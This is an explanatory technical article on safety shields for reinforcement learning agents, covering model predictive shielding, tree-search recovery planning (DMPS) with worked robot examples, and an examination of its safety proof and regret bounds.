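# Monte Carlo tree search as a multi-step safety shield for reinforcement learning, and whether it scales to high-dimensional continuous spaces

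## Safety shields, backup policies and tree search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. A bad action can do serious harm when the agent controls a car or a robot arm, so researchers put a second program, a safety shield, between the agent and the machine. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that it cannot verify as safe. Most shields substitute something crude, such as a full stop or a random safe action. A newer design looks for a better substitute with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It simulates many sequences of future actions and picks one that is safe and still makes progress on the task. It is an open question whether this search remains computationally practical for machines with many moving parts,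 continuous controls and other things moving around them.

### Rewards, and why penalties fall short

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and learning means finding the policy with the largest total future reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. An agent with an accurate Q-function only needs to pick the action with the highest value.

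Subtracting points for accidents may not stop such an agent from taking risks. In the small grid world used for the experiments in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for a collision and loses 1 for every time step. Suppose a shortcut saves two steps but carries a 1% risk of collision. The risk lowers the expected reward by half a point, or by one point if a collision also forfeits the goal. The shortcut saves two points, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it.

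A larger penalty for accidents can work well, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when the best policy for the penalised reward is also the best safe policy, but a trained neural network only approximates the best policy. The agent also has to have some accidents during training before it can learn that they are penalised. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that the method can fail if the designer leaves some detail out of the reward, if the agent meets situations unlike those it trained on, or if it learns to be safe but ignores its task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one comparison agent with a penalty for unsafe steps. It had no safety violations in several tasks, but averaged 3.0 per episode in a simulated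 task with rotating gates, with wide variation between training runs.

### Collision-free and already lost

For example, a robot driving straight toward a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. The robot chooses a new action every half second.

At 5 metres from the wall the robot is safe, because full braking would stop it with a metre to spare. If it holds its speed for one more step, it will be 3 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. Even with full braking, it will be 1.25 metres away after half a second and will hit the wall at 2 metres per second after another half second. A shield that tested only for contact would allow the extra step, because the robot is touching nothing at 3 metres. A check that looked one or two steps ahead would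 also miss the collision, which comes three steps after the robot chooses to hold its speed.

How far ahead a safety check must look depends on how long the robot takes to stop. At speed v and deceleration a, stopping takes v/a seconds, which is two seconds here, or four steps. At double the speed, the robot needs eight steps and four times the distance. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example on a line of numbered positions, with the agent at 3 and an object at 7. If the agent keeps its speed, it moves to 5, and from there it will collide within two steps even if it brakes.

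Moving obstacles require a larger margin. The robot model in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) must keep enough distance to allow for an obstacle that approaches at its top speed V until the robot stops. The obstacle covers V·v/a during the v/a seconds of braking, so an obstacle approaching at 1 metre per second raises the required distance in the example from 4 metres to 6.

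### Masking, replacement and projection

At 5 metres and 4 metres per second, the robot's safe actions for the next half second are to brake at about 0.94 metres per second squared or harder, up to its limit of 2. If it brakes more gently, it won't be able to stop in time. Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they use such a set of safe actions.

Action masking lets the agent choose only from the safe range, here braking between 0.94 and 2. Action replacement lets the agent propose any action, such as holding its speed, and replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action, which may be a fixed failsafe (full braking at 2) or a random draw from the safe range. Action projection instead replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action, which for that proposal is braking at 0.94.

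These methods need different amounts of computation. Masking requires computing a large part of the safe set at every step, because an agent that sees only one or two permitted actions cannot learn which is best. Projection requires defining a distance between actions and solving an optimisation problem. Replacement requires only one safe action, and in complicated, time-critical situations a failsafe controller may be the only feasible option.

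Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one can leave the agent unable to complete its task. If the replacement is always full braking, a robot will stop in front of a wall and stay there. Jin and colleagues observed this with a shield that could only stop the agent, which never collided but also never reached its destination. Tree-search shields also replace unsafe actions, but they are designed to choose the replacement more carefully.

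### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

A hard guarantee is a proof that the system never reaches an unsafe state, given stated assumptions about the model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, which means that it covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system and its surroundings, including measurement errors and disturbances. If an icy floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the proof for a dry floor is still mathematically valid. Developers often also weaken the specification to exclude collisions that someone else makes inevitable.

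Sometimes no policy can meet a hard guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone sharing its airspace with aircraft that may behave very irregularly. A probabilistic guarantee only bounds the chance of harm. In the paper's version, an action is safe if the lowest achievable probability of then reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is below a threshold. The limit on steps matters because over unlimited time even a very rare failure becomes practically certain.

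Another version of the shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that are too much riskier. At the strictest setting it allows only the safest actions, and at the loosest it blocks nothing. Because it never blocks the safest action, the agent can still act when every action is risky.

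Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of the whole run. Koenighofer and colleagues show this with a system whose probability of failure over four steps must be at most 0.1, which the agent can achieve by taking a certain risky action no more than once. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still behave well from the current step onward will allow the risky action at every step, so the agent can take it every time and exceed the limit. A hard guarantee avoids this problem because zero risk at each step means zero risk over the whole run.

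### Backup policies and recoverable states

To give a hard guarantee, a shield must distinguish states like the one at 5 metres from states like the one at 3 metres. One approach is to classify every state in advance. Koenighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts from the unsafe states and works backward, marking each state from which the environment can force the agent into one already marked. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. For continuous systems with general nonlinear dynamics, the usual counterpart is Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

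Model predictive shielding does not need a map of all states. It relies on a backup policy, a simple controller that brings the system to a state where it can stay safe. For the robot, this is full braking. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from there to a state where it can stay safe, within a fixed number of steps N and without passing through an unsafe state. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. If the next state is recoverable, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it discards the action and switches to the backup policy, which is safe because the current state passed the same test one step earlier. In the example, N must be at least 4, or the shield will never let the robot travel at 4 metres per second.

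Bastani, who developed the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), defines lasting safety through equilibrium points, which are safe states where a matching action leaves the state unchanged, such as standing still with the motor off. His backup policy combines a recovery policy, which steers the system to such a point from wherever the agent has taken it, with an equilibrium policy, which holds it there. Without the recovery policy, which can itself come from reinforcement learning, the system could never leave its equilibrium point.

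Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup policy as well as on the physics. A robot 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second cannot brake in time, but if the wall ends just to the left, it might avoid a collision by swerving. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), which uses the term "brake-safe states", likewise notes that requiring robots to always be able to brake without colliding is more conservative than requiring that some collision-free manoeuvre exists. A shield that uses braking as its backup policy will therefore forbid some actions from which a better policy could recover. In exchange, its test takes little compute, just one simulated run of N steps for each proposed action.

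The 2026 work on recovery-based shielding keeps the switch between a learned policy and a backup controller, but it learns its model of the dynamics from data and estimates the model's uncertainty. Its proof therefore gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability of harm.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Once the shield has rejected an action, it could do better than brake. It could search through possible futures for a sequence of actions that keeps to recoverable states and also leads somewhere useful. Monte Carlo tree search does this by growing a tree in which nodes are states and branches are actions, with the present state at the root. Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), in *Beyond Games*, divide each round of the search into phases:

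- **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows one branch after another until it reaches a leaf, a node with no children yet.
- **Expansion.** It adds one or more new nodes below the leaf. The number of actions it tries from each node is the branching factor. A robot's steering angle can take infinitely many values, so in continuous problems the search has to sample a few of them.
- **Evaluation.** It estimates how good each new node is. The classic method plays on at random until the end of the game and notes the result. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, asks a neural network for the estimate instead.
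- **Backpropagation.** It carries the result back up to the root, updating the value and the visit count of every branch along the path.

The rounds repeat until the search has used up its budget of simulations. Most of the cleverness is in the selection phase, which must divide that budget between branches that look good and branches about which little is known. A popular rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which *Learning to Play* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári. The search picks the action i with the highest score:

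score(i) = Wᵢ/nᵢ + c · √(ln N / nᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the total value of the simulations that took action i from this node, nᵢ is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the node, and c is a constant. The first term is the average result so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries the action more often.

Suppose the robot can steer and the wall ends on the left. The search has run 20 simulations from the root, with values between 0 and 1 and c = √2. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

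| Action | Simulations | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Brake hard | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Veer left | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

The search picks veering left, even though it has the worst average, because two simulations are too few to rule it out. If the next two simulations return only 0.2 each, its score falls to 1.49 and the search then tries hard braking, which now scores 1.52.

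The constant c controls how much the search explores before favouring the action that looks best. With c = 0.1 it would have chosen gentle braking straight away. There is no agreed value. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) uses √2 as its default, while Kemmerling and colleagues give 1/√2 as the best choice for outcomes between 0 and 1 and warn that other reward scales may need another value. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the search's value estimate eventually converges to the right one, but that guarantee is of little help to a robot with half a second to decide. Kemmerling and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning does its computation in advance, during training, whereas tree search does it when a decision is needed.

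### Is a short horizon enough?

Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) uses a tree search of this kind where model predictive shielding has only the backup policy. Banerjee and colleagues, who designed DMPS, acknowledge that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the number of future steps the search looks ahead. But they hold that in practice "a reasonably small horizon is sufficient" for an agent to get away from danger. Their experiments used a horizon of five steps.

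Jin and colleagues questioned whether DMPS would scale to long horizons and high-dimensional state and action spaces. Discussing how their own grid-world method might extend to continuous space, they wrote that for such problems "it remains unclear if the proposed approach would be computationally feasible". They thought this concern mattered mainly when obstacles move freely.

The length of the safety check is separate from the depth of the search tree. The braking example shows that a fast machine needs a long safety check, but that check follows one simulated run of the backup policy, so doubling its length only doubles the computation. The number of possible plans in the tree grows exponentially with depth, because each extra step multiplies it by the branching factor. A vehicle does not need a deep tree just because it is heavy and fast. It would need one if all the good ways out began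 with several steps that look unpromising. DMPS partly addresses even this case by using the agent's Q-function to estimate the value of what lies beyond the end of the plan, though the estimate is only as good as the agent's training.

In the DMPS experiments, the moving obstacles and gates followed fixed patterns, and the planner had a perfect model of them. Freely moving obstacles such as pedestrians are harder to handle because no such model is available. Jin and colleagues therefore expect that an extension to continuous space would need separate methods for predicting how obstacles move. They suggest reachability analysis, which computes the set of all places an obstacle could be at a given time.

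## How tree search picks a safe recovery plan

Model predictive shielding (MPS) is a short program that runs before every action. Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) differs only in what happens after the shield rejects an action.

### The test before every action

MPS allows a proposed action only if it leads to a recoverable state. In outline, the algorithm that Bastani gives in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* looks like this:

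```
choose(state):
    proposal = learned_policy(state)
    if recoverable(next_state(state, proposal)):
        return proposal
    return backup_policy(state)

recoverable(state):
    repeat N times:
        if the backup policy can stay safe here for good: return yes
        if state is unsafe: return no
        state = next_state(state, backup_policy(state))
    return no
```

The last line makes the test cautious by answering no if the N steps run out before the system reaches lasting safety, even if one more step would have been enough. Bastani points out that a designer can also add a time limit and have the test answer no when it expires. This can't make the system unsafe, because the backup policy still works from the current state.

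The learned policy takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes the test, which can happen at the next step. If the backup policy has started to slow down a running robot, the robot doesn't have to stop completely first.

For machines with no backup policy as obvious as braking, Bastani trains a recovery policy with reinforcement learning. He runs the learned policy for a random number of steps, discards the run if it ends in an unsafe state, and otherwise rewards the recovery policy for getting from there to a safe resting point. If the recovery policy is badly trained, more states fail the test and the learned policy has less freedom, but this doesn't make the shield unsafe, because the test simulates what the recovery policy will do.

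Some resting points are unstable. For example, a pole balanced upright on a cart will topple at the slightest push. Bastani therefore uses a simple feedback controller near the balance point and computes a region around that point within which the controller keeps the pole up. The test can return yes as soon as the simulation enters this region.

The test above follows a single simulated path, which is enough only if the model predicts the next state exactly. Two variants relax this requirement. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* simulates sets of possible states instead of single states. In its cart-and-pole illustration, these sets contain the true state with 99.99% confidence,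 and a starting state counts as irrecoverable if the sets cross the safety limits. DMPS uses the original test with a deterministic model.

### Stuck in front of an obstacle

An invented example shows where MPS falls short. A point robot moves on a plane, where x is its distance forward in metres and y is its distance to the left. It starts at (0, 0), moving forward at 2 metres per second. Once per second it can change its forward and leftward speeds by up to 1 metre per second each, and it moves at the new velocity until the next change. The backup policy brings both speeds toward zero as fast as it can. A box between x = 2.5 and x = 3.5 blocks the way to the goal. Its left edge is at y = 1.5, and it extends far to the right.

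The learned policy proposes to hold the robot's speed. That would take the robot to (2, 0), still moving at 2 metres per second. The backup policy could slow it to 1 metre per second for the next second, but this would carry it to (3, 0), inside the box. The state at (2, 0) fails the test, so MPS brakes instead. The robot slows to 1 metre per second and moves to (1, 0).

The policy again proposes to hold its speed. This time the proposal passes, because the robot can reach (2, 0) and stop there. On the next step, holding speed would take the robot into the box, so the backup policy stops it at (2, 0), half a metre away. After that, every proposal to move straight ahead fails the test, and the backup policy keeps the robot still. The robot is safe, but it won't reach the goal unless the learned policy proposes something else.

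Jin and colleagues found that their stop-only shield got stuck in the same way. They also warn that shields that intervene only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem in a task where a robot must pass through openings in two rotating walls. When the robot tried to cross the first wall too late, the MPS backup policy pushed it back outside, and it made no progress.

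In these cases, the backup policy brings the robot to the nearest safe resting point, regardless of the goal. Banerjee and colleagues measure the resulting loss as recovery regret, the expected reward lost by taking the replacement action instead of the best one available.

### What the planner maximises

DMPS replaces the last line of the MPS procedure. When a proposal fails the test, it asks a planner for a sequence of actions and falls back on the backup policy only if the planner finds none:

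```
choose(state):
    proposal = learned_policy(state)
    if recoverable(next_state(state, proposal)):
        return proposal
    plan = tree_search(state, Q)
    if plan exists: return first action of plan
    return backup_policy(state)
```

Starting from the current state s₀, the planner looks for actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that maximise

R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ·Q(sₙ, aₙ)

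Here R is the reward for one step, γ is the discount factor, and the model predicts each state from the previous state and action. The planner computes the first n rewards by simulation. The last term is the agent's own Q-value for taking action aₙ in state sₙ. Every state from s₀ to sₙ must also be recoverable by the original backup policy.

This constraint requires that braking would still work at each step of the plan, but the robot doesn't have to brake. The plan can therefore pass close to an obstacle at speed, as long as the robot could still stop in time. The constraint also limits the planner to situations the backup policy can handle, so if that policy only brakes, the planner can't use an escape that depends on swerving.

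Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the role of the Q-function with a robot that has two equally short ways around an obstacle. A puddle that lowers the reward lies on the right, beyond the planning horizon, so the simulated rewards are about the same for both routes. The Q-function assigns a lower value to the right-hand side based on earlier experience, so the planner chooses the left.

Banerjee and colleagues chose Monte Carlo tree search for their implementation, but the formula requires only that the planner eventually finds a plan if one exists and approaches the best plan as its computing budget grows. They name RRT*, a path planner that grows a tree by sampling random points, as another suitable method.

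### Growing the tree

The search starts with the current state as the root and expands it as follows:

1. Sample K actions at random from the continuous action space.
2. Use the model to compute the state that each action leads to.
3. Discard every action that leads to a state from which the backup policy cannot recover.
4. Add each remaining action to the tree as a branch. Set its value estimate, Q̂, to the agent's Q-value for that action, and set its visit count to 1.

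The search tests each action for safety before adding it to the tree, so no later step can pick an unsafe branch, however high its reward. This also avoids exploring what would follow a discarded action. An action may be harmless in itself and be discarded only because it would leave the robot moving too fast to stop.

If all K actions at the root fail the test, the search returns no plan and the backup policy takes over. This can happen even when a safe action exists. In the earlier wall example, the robot had to brake at 0.94 to 2 metres per second squared. If the search samples accelerations uniformly at random between −2 and +2, about 27% of that range is safe, so ten samples would all miss it about 5% of the time. The robot would then brake fully, which is safe but may not be the best choice. The pseudocode doesn't add the backup action to the samples, although that action would always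 pass the test from a recoverable state.

After expanding the root, the search runs a fixed number of rounds, using an upper confidence bound to select its path down the tree. When it reaches a leaf, it expands the leaf as it did the root and picks the new branch with the highest Q̂. It then updates the branches along the path. The search uses the Q-function instead of random playouts.

For a branch that the search has counted N times, the update is

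new Q̂ = (N · old Q̂ + G) / (N + 1)

G is the discounted sum of the simulated rewards from that branch down to the leaf, plus the discounted Q̂ of the best new branch at the leaf. The visit count then goes up by one. Because each branch starts with a count of 1, the agent's initial Q-value has the weight of one visit, and its influence shrinks as simulated results accumulate.

The printed pseudocode numbers the root as node 1 but starts the update loop at node 2, which looks like an indexing error. If the code were run as printed, the branches at the root would keep their initial Q-values, and the search would not influence the first action, which is the only one the robot carries out. In the written description, the search updates every node on the selected path, and the example below does the same.

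When the rounds are over, the search starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest Q̂ at each node until it reaches a leaf. The actions along this path are the plan. In their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues sampled ten actions per node and expanded 100 nodes.

### A tree worked by hand

The point robot is back at (0, 0), moving forward at 2 metres per second, and the shield has just rejected its proposal to hold speed. The search samples K = 3 actions at each node and looks two actions ahead. It simulates the reward for the first action and uses the Q-function from the second action onward, so n = 1 in the formula. The reward for each step is the distance travelled forward in metres, and γ is 0.9. The backup test allows N = 3, which is enough for the robot to stop from 2 metres per second.

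The Q-values are invented. They represent a partly trained agent that still rates driving straight ahead too highly from its starting position. The search expands the root first:

| Action at the root | Next position | Next velocity (forward, left) | Under the backup policy | Initial Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Stops at (1, 0) | 4.0 |
| Brake and veer left | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Stops at (1, 1) | 3.6 |
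| Veer left without braking | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Enters the box at (3, 1) | Discarded |

Veering left without braking doesn't cause a collision during that step, but it leaves the robot half a metre from the box, moving forward too fast to stop and not yet far enough left to pass.

**Round 1.** Both remaining branches have a visit count of 1, so their exploration bonuses are equal and the search picks braking, which has the higher value. It expands the state at (1, 0), where the robot is moving forward at 1 metre per second:

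| Action after braking | Next position | Next velocity (forward, left) | Result of the test | Initial Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | Already inside the box | Discarded |
| Speed up and veer left | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | Already inside the box | Discarded |
| Hold speed | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | Stops at (2, 0) | 2.0 |

Holding speed is the only action left, and it has a low value of 2.0 because the agent has often been stuck at that spot. Braking earned a reward of 1, so the path is worth G = 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. The new estimate for braking is (1 × 4.0 + 2.8) / 2 = 3.4, and its visit count is now 2.

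**Round 2.** Braking and veering left now has both the higher value, 3.6 against 3.4, and the larger exploration bonus, since the search has tried it less. The search follows it and expands the state at (1, 1), where the robot is moving at 1 metre per second both forward and to the left:

| Action after braking and veering left | Next position | Next velocity (forward, left) | Result of the test | Initial Q̂ |
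|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Stops at (2, 2) | 3.5 |
| Speed up | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | Stops at (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| Speed up and straighten out | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | Already inside the box | Discarded |

Speeding up takes the robot past the box. It passes the nearest corner at y = 1.75, a quarter of a metre clear, and ends the step with half a metre to spare on its right. The path is worth G = 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, so the estimate for braking and veering left rises to (1 × 3.6 + 4.6) / 2 = 4.1.

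If the search stops here, its plan is to brake and veer left, then speed up. Using Q-values alone, the agent would have braked in a straight line, which has a value of 4.0 against 3.6 for braking and veering left. Looking one step further reversed the order, because after the robot brakes in a straight line, only one of its three actions is safe, and that action leads to the place where it gets stuck.

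The estimate of 4.1 is lower than the plan's actual score of 4.6 because it still includes the agent's initial guess. More rounds would reduce the weight of that guess and let the search sample actions deeper in the tree. But with three samples per node, the search has compared only three complete plans, so it might have missed a better one, such as veering left more gently.

### Only the first action counts

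The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, which is to brake and veer left. At (1, 1), the learned policy proposes a new action. If that action is to speed up, it passes the test and the planner isn't needed. If it is to speed up and straighten out, the shield rejects it and searches again from the new state.

This means the safety of DMPS doesn't depend on the quality of the plan. Every action the robot takes, whether it comes from the policy, the planner or the backup policy, leads to a recoverable state. A poor plan can therefore waste time, but the robot will still be able to stop.

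Carrying out one action and then planning again is common in model predictive control, an engineering method that repeatedly optimises over a short stretch of the future. Jin and colleagues do the same in their grid worlds. They found that too short a planning horizon can trap the agent in an endless loop, in which each new plan undoes the last. Their remedy is to have the agent occasionally take a random action, which the shield still checks for safety.

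Their shield also intervenes earlier than DMPS. It checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for several steps and starts planning if it would not, while DMPS waits until the next state would be irrecoverable. Waiting interferes with the policy less often but leaves the planner fewer options. In the example, the robot was already so close to the box that it had to brake before it could go around.

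### Learning from rejected actions

DMPS can protect an already trained policy, but Banerjee and colleagues also use the planner during training. The agent stores records of its experience in a replay buffer and later learns from them. A normal record contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward.

When the shield rejects a proposal, the training loop stores two records in a buffer. One contains the state, the rejected action and a large negative reward, but no next state, because the robot never carried out the action. The other is a normal record of the replacement action, with the reward and next state that followed. At the end of the episode, the agent updates its policy and Q-function from the buffer. The implementation uses a modified version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy and Q-functions together.

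Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record a corrected action. The simplest stores the proposed action with the reward of the replacement, as if no correction had taken place. The second adds a penalty to that reward. The third stores only the replacement action, and the fourth stores both the penalised proposal and the replacement. DMPS is closest to the fourth, but its record of the penalised proposal leaves out what happened after the replacement.

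That difference matters when the planner is good. Suppose the training loop in the example credited the rejected proposal, holding speed, with what followed the correction. The proposal's value would be 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, minus the penalty. If the penalty were small, the agent could learn to drive at the box, because the shield always finds a way around it. DMPS gives the rejected action only the penalty and credits braking and veering left with getting around the box.

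The same training loop works with plain MPS, but the replacement action always comes from the backup policy. The agent learns that driving toward the box is bad and that braking is the alternative. It has to find the way around the box through its own exploration, much of which the backup policy cuts short. In the task with two rotating walls, most MPS agents still could not get past the first wall at the end of training.

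With DMPS, the policy learns from the planner's actions, and the planner relies on the Q-function the agent learns. Researchers had already used this kind of loop for board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a tree search acts as the expert and a neural network as its apprentice. The search finds strong moves for one position at a time, and the network learns to generalise them to positions the search has never examined. The network then guides later searches, in what *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls "a cycle of mutual improvement".

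According to the 2017 work, the speed of such learning is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the apprentice can match the expert. The network can't learn anything from the search if the search finds nothing better than what the network would already do.

DMPS couples the planner and the agent more loosely. The planner runs only when the shield rejects an action, so its examples all come from the edge of the safe region. The agent learns from the rewards these examples bring rather than copying them directly, so a poor plan is stored in the replay buffer with its low reward.

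Early in training, the planner produces poor plans. Banerjee and colleagues show one run in which the robot got through the first rotating wall, spent a long time trying to cross the second, then retreated and remained stuck before getting through. Another robot got past both walls but could not reliably reach the goal in the centre. In both cases the model was perfect, so the simulated part of the objective was correct, but the Q-function used at the end of the plan was still inaccurate. The plans improved as the Q-function did.

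The trained policy should eventually propose safe and useful actions, so that the planner is rarely needed. This saves computation, because the search runs only when a proposed action is rejected.

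## What the proofs guarantee

Banerjee and colleagues make two theoretical claims for DMPS. The first is that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, during or after training. The second is that the reward the agent loses through the shield's interventions shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. The proof of the safety claim is short and hardly involves the tree search. The reward claim depends on the search and on the agent's Q-function, and it is much weaker than it seems.

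### Safety by induction

The safety proof goes step by step through time. Bastani gave it for MPS in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, and DMPS adds one case. Suppose the agent is in a recoverable state. The shield then does one of the following:

- It lets the learned policy's action through, but only if the next state is recoverable.
- It carries out the first action of a plan. The search keeps only actions that lead to recoverable states, so the next state is recoverable.
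- It carries out the backup policy's action. If the backup policy needs t steps to reach lasting safety from here, it needs t − 1 from the next state. If the system is already in a lasting safe state, the backup policy keeps it there.

The next state is recoverable in every case, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe. The proof does not depend on the learned policy or the Q-function, so it holds from the first training episode, when the network's actions are close to random.

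The proof for model predictive shielding (MPS) requires an exact, deterministic model. The shield tests the predicted next state, but the next step of the induction starts from the actual one. MPS allows states from which the backup policy only just succeeds, so a robot that ends up a few centimetres from its predicted position can be in a state where the backup policy fails. With moving obstacles, the model also has to predict their movements exactly, because an obstacle can hit a parked robot.

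The backup policy must also be able to keep the system safe indefinitely once the system reaches the policy's resting region. Even Bastani's cart-and-pole experiment falls slightly short of this requirement. His method for computing the region around the balance point works for polynomial equations of motion, but the cart and pole's equations aren't polynomial, so he used an approximation. He acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in such cases, but considers the approximation accurate enough in practice.

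The proof also assumes that computation takes no time. At 4 metres per second, the robot 5 metres from the wall will be too close to stop after a quarter of a second. Planning took 0.4 seconds on average in the DMPS experiments. If the robot kept its speed during the search, it would be 3.4 metres from the wall when the plan arrived.

A shield on a real machine needs a deadline at which it stops searching and either uses the best plan so far or brakes. Braking is the backup action and requires no search, so it can be ready in advance. The shield could also start planning one step early, since it can use an exact model to predict the next state. The proof holds however poor the search is, as long as a tested plan or the backup action is ready in time.

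### What recovery regret measures

Let V\*(s) be the most total discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the most it can collect if it first takes action a. If the shield's replacement action is a, the loss is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). Recovery regret is the average of this loss:

RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)) ]

I(s) is 1 if the shield intervenes in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The average is over the states the agent visits, and a visit at time t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to one, so recovery regret is a weighted average of the loss per step. Over a whole run, interventions reduce the total discounted reward by RR/(1 − γ), which is 100 times RR when γ = 0.99.

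Recovery regret counts only the loss from each intervention's own action and assumes perfect behaviour afterwards. An agent with no recovery regret can therefore still perform badly if its own policy is poor in the states where the shield does not intervene.

### The bound for one state

A plan's score is its simulated reward for n steps plus γⁿ times the agent's Q-value at the end. The proof uses two error terms. B is the largest difference between the agent's Q-function and Q\* in any state the agent can reach in n steps. The planner's error, ε_m, is the largest gap in any state between the best possible score and the score of the plan it finds with a sampling limit of m.

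With these definitions, the loss from one intervention is at most

2Bγⁿ + ε_m

Let a₀ be the first action of the plan. The bound follows in four steps:

1. After a₀, the agent could simply carry out the rest of the plan and then behave optimally. Q\*(s, a₀) is therefore at least as high as the plan's true value.
2. The plan's true value and its score differ only in the Q-value at the end, so the true value is at most Bγⁿ below the score.
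3. The plan's score is at most ε_m below the score of the best sequence of actions.
4. The score of that best sequence is at most Bγⁿ below its true value, which is V\*(s).

Together these give Q\*(s, a₀) ≥ V\*(s) − 2Bγⁿ − ε_m.

B is doubled because the Q-function can overestimate the value at the end of a bad plan and underestimate it at the end of the best one. Suppose two routes earn the same reward within the horizon. Beyond it, the left route is worth 50 and the right one 32, but the Q-function estimates 41 and 42, so its largest error is 10. The planner takes the right route and loses 18γⁿ, close to the maximum of 20γⁿ.

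### How much a longer horizon helps

The bound is useful only if B is limited. Banerjee and colleagues prove three versions of the theorem, with different assumptions about the Q-function and the task. In each, they let m go to infinity and assume that ε_m then goes to zero. O(γⁿ) means at most a constant times γⁿ.

| Assumptions | Consequence for B | Recovery regret |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's Q-function is within ε of Q\* everywhere | B is at most ε | O(εγⁿ) |
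| The reward per step is bounded, the set of states and actions is compact (closed and bounded), and the agent's Q-function is continuous | B is at most a constant | O(γⁿ) |
| Both Q-functions change at a limited rate, each step moves the state a limited distance, and the starting states and actions are bounded | B grows at most linearly with the distance from the start | O(nγⁿ) |

The last version allows for a robot that can drive away without limit.

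All three bounds eventually shrink exponentially as the horizon n grows, but slowly if γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, a five-step horizon reduces the factor γⁿ by only 5%, to 0.95. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 229 steps, or almost two minutes for a robot that acts every half second. With γ = 0.9 it takes 22 steps, but the agent then gives very little weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away.

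The constants matter too. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, true values lie between −100 and 100. If the agent's Q-values stay in the same range, B could be as high as 200, and the O(γⁿ) bound for five steps is 380. But no action can lose more than 200, the width of the range, so this bound adds nothing until the horizon reaches 69 steps.

The O(nγⁿ) version is weaker still. Written out, its bound is a constant times γⁿ · (n + γ/(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99, this factor is 99 with no look-ahead and 98.9 with five steps. The factor takes 388 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

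In the remaining version, the Q-function is accurate. If it is never wrong by more than one point, the loss is at most 1.90 points with a five-step horizon and 1.98 with a one-step horizon. The bound is small because the Q-function is accurate, and the horizon hardly affects it.

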